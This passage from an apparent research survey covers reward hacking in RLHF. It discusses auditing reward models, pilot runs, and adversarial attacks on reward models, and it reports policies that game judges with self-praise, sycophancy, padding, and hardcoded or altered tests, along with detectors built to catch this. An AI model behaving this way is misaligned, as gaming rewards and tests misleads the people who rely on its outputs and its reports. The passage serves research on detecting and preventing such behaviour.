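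In the published examples for the conspiracy and unethical topics, the original answer is often a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that", and the edit adds a sentence about mental health or about how people get caught. For some confirmed features, the reward model may just prefer almost any relevant sentence to a bare refusal, and using three rewriters doesn't rule this out. Adding a harmless sentence of the same length would test this, but the paper has no such control.

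The choice of judge also matters, because the method will count a mere difference in taste between the judge and the reward model as a fault in the reward model. Wang and colleagues expect the choice to make little difference because the edited answers are plainly worse. That is true of triple spaces and invented quotations, but it's less clear for the suggestion to see a professional "if this is causing you distress", which one reader may find patronizing and another considerate.

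### What the search can miss

The search found biases in 7 topics, but it may have missed some in the other 13. To estimate how much the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases for three features that a program can detect exactly: section headers, lists, and openings such as "Sure". They added a bonus to an ordinary reward model's score whenever the feature was present, and subtracted the same amount in a second copy used as the judge. They added random noise to both to represent the effects of everything else. They tested only whether the first stage would propose the planted feature.

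It often did, even when the noise was far larger than the bonus. But if the first stage proposes "uses lists" whether or not lists earn more reward, it is listing conspicuous features without using the scores, and only the later tests detect the bias. A language model would think of headers and lists anyway, so the result may not carry over to more unusual features.

The share of answers with the feature mattered more. The search succeeded most often when a fair number of answers had the feature and a fair number didn't, and less often towards either extreme. Each estimate is based on ten trials. A search that starts from samples has difficulty finding features that are missing from them. This limitation is somewhat less worrying because policy optimization also has difficulty exploiting features missing from its own samples. But the search used answers from six general models, and a policy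 that training has already changed may produce features that none of those models did.

The search varies its candidates over several rounds to find features that the first samples lack, as it did with triple spaces. Wang and colleagues compared the five-round search with a three-round version and a flat one that tests all 320 candidates at once. They scored each version by adding up R(A) over the biases it found, giving less credit to a bias that resembled a stronger one. The five-round search did best and the flat one worst. They ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any biases, so they call for more runs before drawing firm conclusions.

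### Scoring every one-token answer

Another method tests every possible answer of a given length, so it needs no samples, rewriters or judge. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

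Of two models from the same developer, the one based on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and the one based on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Llama-based model ranked "homosexuals" second-lowest of all tokens, below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suggest that words for such groups appear mostly in rejected responses in safety data, so the reward model learns to penalize the words themselves. More common words also tended to score higher. After they controlled for how positive each word is, this effect was significant in five of the ten models for this question and in eight when they asked for the worst thing ever.

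The search covers every possible one-token answer, but policies rarely write such answers. For longer ones, Christian and colleagues used a gradient-based method that swaps tokens one at a time to raise the reward. For a prompt asking for the best thing ever, the method found a garbled string about authentic love that ended "Cheers friend!" and scored 9.68, about twice the score of the best single word in the earlier test. A policy is unlikely to produce that string. Christian and colleagues say it is unclear how these preferences interact with the starting model and the KL penalty during training.

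The contrast between love and freedom was systematic. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used 54 versions of the question and a psychologists' dictionary of words for agency (such as "success") and communion (such as "friends"). For positive questions, reward models based on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than reward models based on Gemma did. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning.

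They also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

r(x, y) = β × log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt,

so any two language models define a reward that would turn one into the other. Weighting each token's log ratio by its average probability under the two models keeps junk tokens from dominating. By this measure, the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B ranks "Freedom" highest and "Love" second-lowest, just above a Markdown symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models they tried.

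To see whether preference training removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both base models with the same data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early but then persisted. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models from another developer still had a large gap after more than 630,000, possibly because their training deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text.

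Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a better answer, so this isn't clearly a bias in the sense used here. But it means an auditor can't assume that two reward models trained on the same comparisons share preferences. Christian and colleagues expect the difference to carry over to policies trained with these reward models, but they did not train any.

### Training a model to explain the scores

The search by Wang and colleagues starts afresh for every topic and discards the information from failed proposals. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses both successes and failures to train a language model to propose better explanations. This model, the explainer, reads a prompt and two responses, one with a higher reward, and describes a feature that might explain the higher reward. A rewriter then adds that feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one.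 The explanation passes if the reward rises when the feature is added and falls when it is removed. DPO then trains the explainer to prefer explanations that pass over ones that fail.

The explainers were tested on 300 unseen response pairs for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair. Between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for a method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. If any change in the right direction counts as a success, random changes would pass about 25% of the time. Feedback from the reward model helps, but more than half of the trained explainers' proposals fail at least one test, even though they are plausible.

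Imperfect rewrites remain a problem even for features that pass both tests. In one example, the proposed feature was a question asking which kind of wave the user meant. The weaker response ended by asking whether there are water waves on the moon, and the rewriter replaced that question with the clarifying one. The reward rose from −4.16 to −1.69, but deleting the irrelevant question may account for part of the gain.

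He et al. used 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B to identify six features that a policy might exploit: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, adding neighbouring topics, decisive wording, and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. They then had GPT-4o add such features to rejected responses and fine-tuned the reward model to keep preferring the better response. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of responses that exploit superficial features, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary comparisons raised it to 76.2%, so about 2.5 of the 8.5 points came from targeting the discovered features. The other two reward models tested gained 3.1 and 0.4 points more from the targeted training than from ordinary comparisons.

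## Best-of-N sampling and small policies as trial optimizers

Statistics and probes test features that someone has already thought of, and automated search tests features that a language model proposes. An optimizer needs no such list because it moves toward whatever scores well, and people can then read the outputs to see what changed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, a feature few people would have thought to check. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues that listing every way to exploit a reward model in advance is intractable. A pilot run can reveal some of these exploits before the full run.

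### Best-of-N as a pilot

Best-of-N is the easiest pilot to run because it requires no training. Someone only has to compare the winning responses with ordinary ones. Yu and colleagues did this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, an OpenAssistant reward model and N up to 512. On grade-school maths, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a set of hard reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They also tried ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response, as measured by how well a small network could predict the reward model's activations. At N = 512, this method scored 80.3% on the maths and 22.1% on the reasoning problems, so by then selecting on reward was lowering accuracy.

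The distance that best-of-N moves from the starting policy has a simple formula. For any response, let u be the share of the starting policy's responses to that prompt that score lower. For a single random response, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N·u^(N−1), because any of the N draws could win and the other N − 1 must all score lower. This density is also the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the response's probability. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm, log N + (N − 1) log u. For the winner, log u averages −1/N, so if no two responses tie,

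KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The KL divergence is about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 16, 3.2 at N = 64 and 5.2 at N = 512. Each further doubling of N adds only about 0.7.

The factor N·u^(N−1) is never larger than N, so best-of-64 can make a response at most 64 times as likely. It never selects a response that the starting policy doesn't write, and it hardly ever selects one much rarer than 1 in 64. Training can go further because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Suppose five independent features each appear in 2% of responses and each add 0.5 to the reward. Only about one response in 300 million has all five, so best-of-64 would almost never find one. Training can reinforce each feature separately, and with β at 0.1 the optimal policy has all five in 24% of its responses. That policy has a KL divergence of about 12 nats from the starting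 policy. Best-of-N would need roughly 400,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence, and it would still find a response with all five features on fewer than one prompt in 700.

Best-of-N is therefore best suited to features that the starting policy already produces fairly often, such as length. Fein and colleagues used it this way to check their probe.

### Two results from 2022

Two papers from 2022 reached opposite conclusions about whether a weak optimizer can substitute for a strong one. Both papers used systems that are now very old, but researchers still rely on their findings.

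Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted a true reward that they could measure as often as they liked. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of them. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward, which rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit well:

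best-of-N: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and change smoothly with the size of the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). The best-of-N formula was chosen using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This tested its ability to forecast overall quality, but not any particular feature.

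Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-N, both to reach the same gain in gold reward and to reach the later decline. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas best-of-N's KL grows with the logarithm of N. A pilot and a full run at the same KL may therefore have been optimized by very different amounts. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. This suggests comparing a best-of-N pilot with a training run at equal proxy reward instead of equal KL.

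In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same, which surprised them. They saw similar results with proxy reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

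If this held generally, a small policy would be a good stand-in for a large one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites the finding to justify using a policy with only 410 million parameters. But the finding comes from two policy sizes, which is weak evidence that it holds generally. Gao and colleagues call for tests on more sizes. They also warn that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, so the trends may not hold for stronger models.

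Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that policy size could matter a great deal. They tested nine flawed reward formulas that they wrote themselves, rather than learned reward models of text, in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, an Atari game and insulin dosing. For each formula they trained networks of many sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times as big as the smallest. Optimizing the formula lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop came suddenly as the networks grew.

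In one traffic simulation, the true goal included short journeys, but the reward function rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the highway traffic didn't have to slow down, but the people on the ramp were stuck there. A pilot run with a small network would have produced a sensible policy and wouldn't have revealed this strategy.

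Pan and colleagues also tried flagging networks whose actions differed from those of a small, trusted network. Each detector they report had an AUC below 0.60 on at least one task.

Both results could be true. The networks in the simulations learned from scratch, and the small ones may have been unable to learn the harmful strategy. A small pretrained language model can already write long, flattering or heavily formatted answers, so a pilot with one would probably find exploits of that kind but miss those that take more skill, such as a persuasive but wrong proof. Neither paper tested this explanation.

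### Newer tests across policy sizes

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on creative writing. Their reward models, or judges, are language models that read two stories and choose the better one. They trained each policy on these choices with online DPO, using new pairs of the policy's own stories at each step. "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning before choosing, while "answer-only" judges give just the choice. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplies the gold ratings.

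With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the two smallest policies reached their best gold ratings near the end of the run, at about 460 steps. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion policy peaked around step 130, higher than any of the others, and then declined. A pilot of this judge with the smallest policy would have shown little or no decline during the run. With an answer-only judge of the same size, larger policies got higher ratings, and the 8-billion policy peaked at step 450. The effect of policy size therefore depended on the reward model, and a pilot at one size could not have shown which case applied.

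These experiments are limited because the gold ratings come from a learned judge, the curves are not averages over repeated runs, and Raychev and colleagues do not claim to know why the larger policies declined sooner. But the results give a good reason to run pilots. On fixed pairs of stories, the thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did at every size, yet the answer-only judges trained policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. A developer who chose between them by accuracy on a fixed set of responses would have made the wrong choice, at least by the gold judge's standard.

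At its peak, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge opened 94% of its stories with the same line, a fault that the ratings did not reveal. Anyone reading twenty of the stories would notice, so people should read a pilot's outputs as well as have a better judge score them.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policy size hardly mattered. It trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check each answer against a list of criteria. A reference panel reviewed the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited as training went on. The share that the panel rejected rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes, so a 7-billion-parameter pilot would have been a fair guide to the 32-billion-parameter run. The smallest policy in this study is nearly as large as the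 largest in the creative-writing study. Size may matter mainly below several billion parameters, which would explain both results, but neither study covers the whole range.

Small policies can also exaggerate a problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model, and found that smaller models extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length. A pilot with a 0.6-billion-parameter policy might therefore overstate a 4-billion-parameter policy's drift toward long answers while missing a decline that only the larger policy reaches.

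The amount of optimization matters as well as the size of the policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) extends the 2022 work with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It finds that the performance one can achieve grows roughly in proportion to

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds log M, a larger budget brings no further gain, and overoptimization can set in. For 100,000 comparisons log M is 11.5, compared with 3.2 nats for best-of-64. The formula leaves out constants, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that best-of-64 may stop well before the point where a reward model trained on that much data begins to mislead.

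### Training a policy to find bad answers

Ordinary optimization produces real improvements along with exploits, which makes the exploits harder to see. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The responses were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting, so the researchers trained another policy specifically to find bad answers with high rewards.

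Their method, Adv-RM, uses the target reward model R₁ and a second reward model R₂. The attacking policy's reward is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise.

T is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, and C is large enough that a response scoring below T always gets a lower reward than one scoring above it. The policy's reward is highest for responses that the target scores above T and the second reward model scores very low. The weight λ needs to be large, and the experiments used values from 8 to 12. In a test with a synthetic gold reward, equal weights cut the success rate from 93% to 16%.

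The attacking policy had 8 billion parameters, and the targets had 27, 70 and 340 billion. An attack succeeded if the target scored the policy's response above an ordinary response while a judge preferred the ordinary one. The table gives success rates in percent. Four people judged 50 samples for each method.

| Target reward model | Ordinary training, run too long (human judges) | Adv-RM (human judges) | Adv-RM (DeepSeek-R1) | Adv-RM (Llama 405B) |
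|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma, 27B | 20 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 24 | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 18 | 79 | 76 | 82 |

A policy one fortieth the size of the largest reward model could reliably exploit it. Each reward model had a different weakness. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to responses without punctuation.

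People judged 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model successful, but Llama 405B judged only 24% successful. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also fool language-model judges. If a pilot is scored only by such a judge, the judge could miss serious exploits that the pilot found.

Attacks involving the 27-billion-parameter model transferred weakly, and attacks on either Nemotron model did not transfer to the other at all. The method partly explains this, because the 70-billion-parameter model served as R₂ in the attack on the 340-billion-parameter one, so the policy was trained to get low scores from the smaller model. For the same reason, Adv-RM misses any flaw that both reward models share. Length bias and sycophancy could easily be shared, since reward models often learn from similar comparisons.

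It is less clear whether ordinary training would have found these weaknesses. When Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 attack pairs to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. The attacks and ordinary reward hacking therefore probably exploit some of the same weaknesses. But ordinary training that ran too long mostly produced excess formatting, and the paper does not show it producing gibberish or unpunctuated text. The attack stopped working after two rounds of adding attack pairs and retraining, but the full method with both rounds used three times as much compute as standard RLHF. Training one attacking policy took as many GPU-hours as an ordinary run with a policy of that size, so the attack is a low-compute pilot only if the final policy is much larger.

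*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second reward model with a detector. A policy called the Hacker learns to score highly on a frozen reward model. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's activations just before the final score and learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good answers. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects an exploit, so it has to keep finding exploits that the Auditor doesn't yet detect.

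They studied sycophancy, length bias and code gaming, in which a policy passes visible tests by hardcoding the expected outputs or changing the tests. In one check, they took 500 good responses and 500 exploits, all with high rewards, which averaged 0.91 and 0.89 respectively. The Auditor's average probability that a response was genuine was 0.89 for the good responses and 0.21 for the exploits. The activations evidently contained information about the exploits that the reward did not reflect.

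They then used the trained Auditor to reduce the reward of suspicious responses during normal training. An 8-billion Llama policy gave sycophantic answers 34.1% of the time before training, 67.6% after ordinary PPO, and 36.4% with the Auditor. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's outputs instead gave 43.1%, and Adv-RM gave 47.6%. Adv-RM's weaker result is consistent with its two reward models sharing a bias toward agreement.

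The exploits also spread between tasks. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training one only on sycophancy raised its code gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%. Both baselines are the model before any training, so reinforcement learning in general may account for part of the increase. The results are still a good reason to test a pilot policy on tasks far from its training prompts.

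The Auditor transferred less evenly. It reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77 when trained on sycophancy and tested on length bias, or the reverse. The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 when either the training or the test exploits came from code, so a detector that works on one kind of exploit may be nearly useless on another.

Beigi and colleagues started the Hacker from the same 7- or 8-billion-parameter model as the final policy, so their results don't show whether a small policy can stand in for a large one. They also chose the three kinds of exploit beforehand and prepared a test for each. Adv-RM is therefore better evidence that an optimizer can find features nobody listed.

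### What a clean pilot means

Suppose someone runs best-of-64 on 500 prompts, reads the 500 winners and finds no exploits. If an exploit would have won whenever it appeared, then none of the 32,000 samples contained it. A standard rule puts the 95% upper limit on its frequency at three divided by the number of samples, or about 1 in 10,000. But if an exploit with a frequency just under that limit adds 1.2 to the reward and β is 0.1, the optimal policy would use it in about 94% of its responses. The limit is too low if the exploit sometimes loses to better answers, or if a reader can overlook it.

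A small policy trained as a pilot can find rarer exploits than best-of-N can, but if it finds none, that result applies only to policies of about the same ability, on similar prompts, up to the reward that the pilot reached. Within those limits, the result is decent evidence that the reward model has no obvious, easily exploited flaw. It is weak evidence about a much stronger policy, and no evidence about faults that the reward model shares with the judge that evaluates the pilot. Finding an exploit is more informative, because it proves that the flaw exists and that at least one optimizer can reach it. Developers can learn more from a pilot that finds no exploits by continuing it until its reward is higher than they expect the full run to reach.

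## Planted biases: which ones reinforcement learning finds, and when

Someone who has found a bias in a reward still doesn't know whether training will exploit it, or how soon. Ordinary rewards make this hard to study, because they have many biases at once and nobody can measure the true quality of every response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by adding one known bias at a time to a reward and training a policy against it. They call their test bed CHERRL. (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also planted biases, but only to see whether their search would propose them.)

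### A reward with one known bias

In CHERRL, the reward comes from a language model acting as a judge, not from a reward model trained on comparisons. The judge grades each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. Developers use such rewards for tasks like medical advice, where no program can check the answer. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguish essential facts, important reasoning, optional extras and common pitfalls. Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, and the judge marks it as met (sₖ = 1) or not (sₖ = 0). In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

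reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ.

A response that meets two criteria with weights 5 and 2 but misses one with weight 3 gets 0.7.

CHERRL uses two judges. The first grades the response against the rubric, which gives the clean reward. The second checks only for the planted feature and returns b = 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if not. The policy trains on

proxy reward = clean reward + α·b,

with α = 0.5 in the main experiments. Adding the feature is then worth as much as meeting half the rubric.

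Wang and colleagues planted four kinds of bias in each of two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, for eight runs in total. The lexical bias rewarded certain words, such as "empower" in one dataset and a closing "feel free" in the other. The tone bias rewarded polite or reassuring closing phrases, and the self-praise bias rewarded statements that the answer was good or met the request. The format bias rewarded a rigid three-part structure. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B.

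### Defining the onset

Wang and colleagues tracked two signals at every training step to determine when hacking began. The first was the average gap between the proxy and clean rewards. The second was the share of responses with a proxy reward of at least 0.99 that contained the planted feature, which they detected with fixed text-matching rules. They smoothed both signals over five steps and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which both reached their thresholds.

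No single pair of thresholds is obviously right, so the onset estimate uses all twelve combinations of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four share thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each pair gives a candidate step. The most frequent candidate becomes the onset, with ties going to the earlier step, and the earliest and latest give a range. *SimHack* (2026) instead defines the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack.

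The two signals overlap because both measure how often responses use the shortcut. The proxy and clean rewards differ only by α·b, so the gap between them equals α times the share of responses in which the second judge found the feature. A gap of 0.10 therefore means that 20% of responses earned the bonus. Either signal can appear while the clean reward is still rising. The training curves show separately that, after the onset, the proxy reward kept climbing while the clean reward levelled off or fell.

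Five of the authors also checked whether people can see the shortcuts. They took 120 responses from before, around and after the onset in four of the runs, and labelled each as showing no shortcut, a weak one or a dominant one. They didn't know the training step or the reward. All five agreed on 85 responses, and 34 of the 35 disagreements involved only neighbouring labels. This shows people can recognize the shortcuts consistently, but the reported agreement figures don't test whether the onset is at the right step. In a separate check of the clean reward, two authors' scores differed from it by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

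### The same bonus, different outcomes

The policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight runs. The table gives the onset with its range, an odds ratio explained below, and a benchmark score after training, from IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench for the others. Training without a planted bias gave 33.3 on IFBench and 47.4 on HealthBench.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
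|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | none | – | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | none | – | – |

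An auditor who tested these eight rewards with counterfactual pairs would have measured the same 0.5 bonus in each. Yet on HealthBench, the policy exploited the tone bias first and never exploited the format bias, while on VerInstruct it exploited the format bias first and never exploited the tone bias. Knowing the exact size of a bias was therefore not enough to predict whether or when the policy would exploit it.

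How early a bias took hold was also a poor guide to how much damage it did. Self-praise was the last bias to take hold in both datasets, so a short pilot run would have missed it, but it lowered the benchmark scores the most, by 9.6 and 11.3 points compared with training without a planted bias.

### Entanglement with the task

Wang and colleagues explain the differences in onset by how closely each bias is entangled with the task, that is, whether the shortcut tends to occur in good answers. They measured this over the first 60 steps as

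odds ratio = (odds of the shortcut in successful responses) / (odds of the shortcut in unsuccessful ones),

where a response is successful if its clean reward is above 0.5. If the ratio is above 1, training on the task alone would tend to spread the shortcut, and the bonus speeds this up. If it is below 1, the task works against the shortcut.

Within each dataset, biases with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets. But with three runs per dataset, chance would produce this order in both datasets one time in 36. The explanation was also proposed after the runs, and it relies on data from their first 60 steps. By then, the tone bias on HealthBench was only eight steps from its onset.

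The covariance rule suggests that entanglement is only part of the explanation. With this proxy reward, the initial growth of the shortcut is proportional to

Cov(b, clean reward) + α·p(1 − p),

where p is the share of responses that already have it. Entanglement affects only the first term. To compare the sizes, suppose that the clean reward is always 0 or 1 and that half the responses without the shortcut succeed. With an odds ratio of 0.53, 35% of the responses with the shortcut would succeed, and with 1.09, 52% would. Including the bonus, the shortcut is then worth 0.35 in one case and 0.52 in the other. That is a factor of 1.5, while the onsets of these two biases differ by a factor of four. How often the policy used each shortcut at the start probably accounts for much of the rest, and the odds ratio leaves this out. Wang and colleagues do suggest rarity as the reason for the two runs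 without hacking.

They also varied the strength, α, of two of the biases. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset earlier, from step 133 to 70 for the lexical bias on HealthBench and from 316 to 262 for the format bias on VerInstruct. They say the link between odds ratio and onset holds at every strength, but their figures don't support this. They report odds ratios for three strengths over two time windows, and in five of the six comparisons the bias with the higher ratio had the later onset. Since the two biases were in different datasets, this is weak evidence either way.

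After the onset, shortcut use grew quickly in five of the six runs, rising by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the format bias, whose slower growth Wang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of producing the format. When they asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded 95% to 100% of the time for the other three but only 66% for the format. The format also took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses at every value of α. That fits their explanation, but the format could also have been spreading for reasons other than the bonus. Counting how often it appears in a run without the bonus would distinguish the two.

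### Frequency times acceptance

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the role of frequency directly. They used judges that compare a maths answer with the correct one and sometimes accept worthless text, such as a lone "{" or "Thought process:". The judges' flaws were real, and the experimenters controlled how often the policy produced each exploit. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on its own correct answers, with 14 kinds of exploit each replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They then computed each exploit's exposure,

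exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the exploit × share the judge accepts,

which is the number of rewarded exploits to expect in each step.

An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. The judge's general accuracy did not help predict exploitation. On hard problems, the policies exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run.

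Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In four, they blocked one exploit by rule, and in three of these, exposure correctly predicted which exploit would take hold next. In the other six, they planted two exploits, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, chosen so that exposure's prediction differed from that of either acceptance or frequency alone. In all six, exposure predicted the right exploit and a correct range for its onset. These count as predictions by the standard set at the start, but they cover only the first exploit to take hold. In three of the six runs, the other exploit later replaced it, once after 130 steps.

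A variant of the score was slightly better at separating exploits that took hold from those that didn't (AUC 0.993 versus 0.974). The variant subtracts the judge's average acceptance rate from its acceptance rate for the exploit, then divides by the standard deviation of the reward. This is the covariance rule in the units GRPO uses.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so an accepted exploit receives more credit when honest attempts usually fail. Accepted exploits received about 2.6 times as much credit on hard problems as on easy ones.

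The main limitation is that the policy rarely produced these exploits on its own. They appeared in 19 of 174,760 responses before the fine-tuning, and runs without planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. A very flawed judge can therefore be harmless for a particular policy, at least for a while.

### Finding the onset in the training log

Wang and colleagues also used their six hacked runs to test detectors. Their own detector, RHDA, is a language-model agent that reads the training log, including the prompts, rubrics, responses and proxy rewards, but not the clean rewards or the planted bias. It compares early and late responses, proposes a possible shortcut, and narrows down the step at which the shortcut starts to spread.

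The better of two versions was off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The format run accounted for 82 of these, although its estimate was still inside the range given by the twelve threshold pairs. The other five runs had errors of between 4 and 16 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 steps with the same language model and by 269 to 420 with Anthropic's models. A simpler monitor, which judged a few responses at each of 16 steps in isolation, missed the hacking in three runs.

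RHDA works on finished logs, so it can date the onset of hacking only after the fact. All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often it raises false alarms. The two runs without hacking could have been used to test this. The agent also sometimes misidentified the cause of hacking even when it dated the onset well. In the HealthBench tone run, it came within seven steps of the onset but described the shortcut as padding with meta-commentary. A developer who acted on that description might have left the tone bias in place.

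### How natural biases differ

At least one of the planted biases also occurs naturally. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports that policies in early training runs wrote lines such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found the same behaviour on science questions, and its frequency depended heavily on the starting policy. They trained two policies against the same judge. One had first imitated complete answers from a larger model that could see the rubric. The other had written its own answers and learned from the larger model's token-by-token predictions on them. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a text search flagged claims of meeting the rubric, or similar self-description, in 75.2% of the first policy's responses and 1.7% of the second's. When the judge regraded the flagged responses with instructions not to credit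 such claims, the first policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889.

Other natural errors look less like a planted bonus. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* classified 53,447 cases in which the judge credited a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. In 36% the response met only part of the criterion, in 35% the judge credited something the response did not state or did not support, and in 29% it accepted loosely related content. These proportions barely changed during training. The rise of about 25 points in rejected criteria, described earlier, started from 39% at the first check. This kind of hacking has no single shortcut that can be counted and no clear step at which it begins.

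Overall quality can still rise and then fall during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics and had a stronger judge grade it every 20 steps on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same responses kept rising to 72%. They point out that a constant bias in a judge would only shift its curve up or down, so it couldn't make the two curves move in opposite directions.

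CHERRL's clean reward would also miss faults in the rubric itself, because the clean judge grades with the same rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, such faults had a large effect on a policy trained with a strong judge on medical questions. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, so the policy could raise its score by adding material even as its answers became less accurate and less relevant.

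## Predicting when hacking starts from smaller runs

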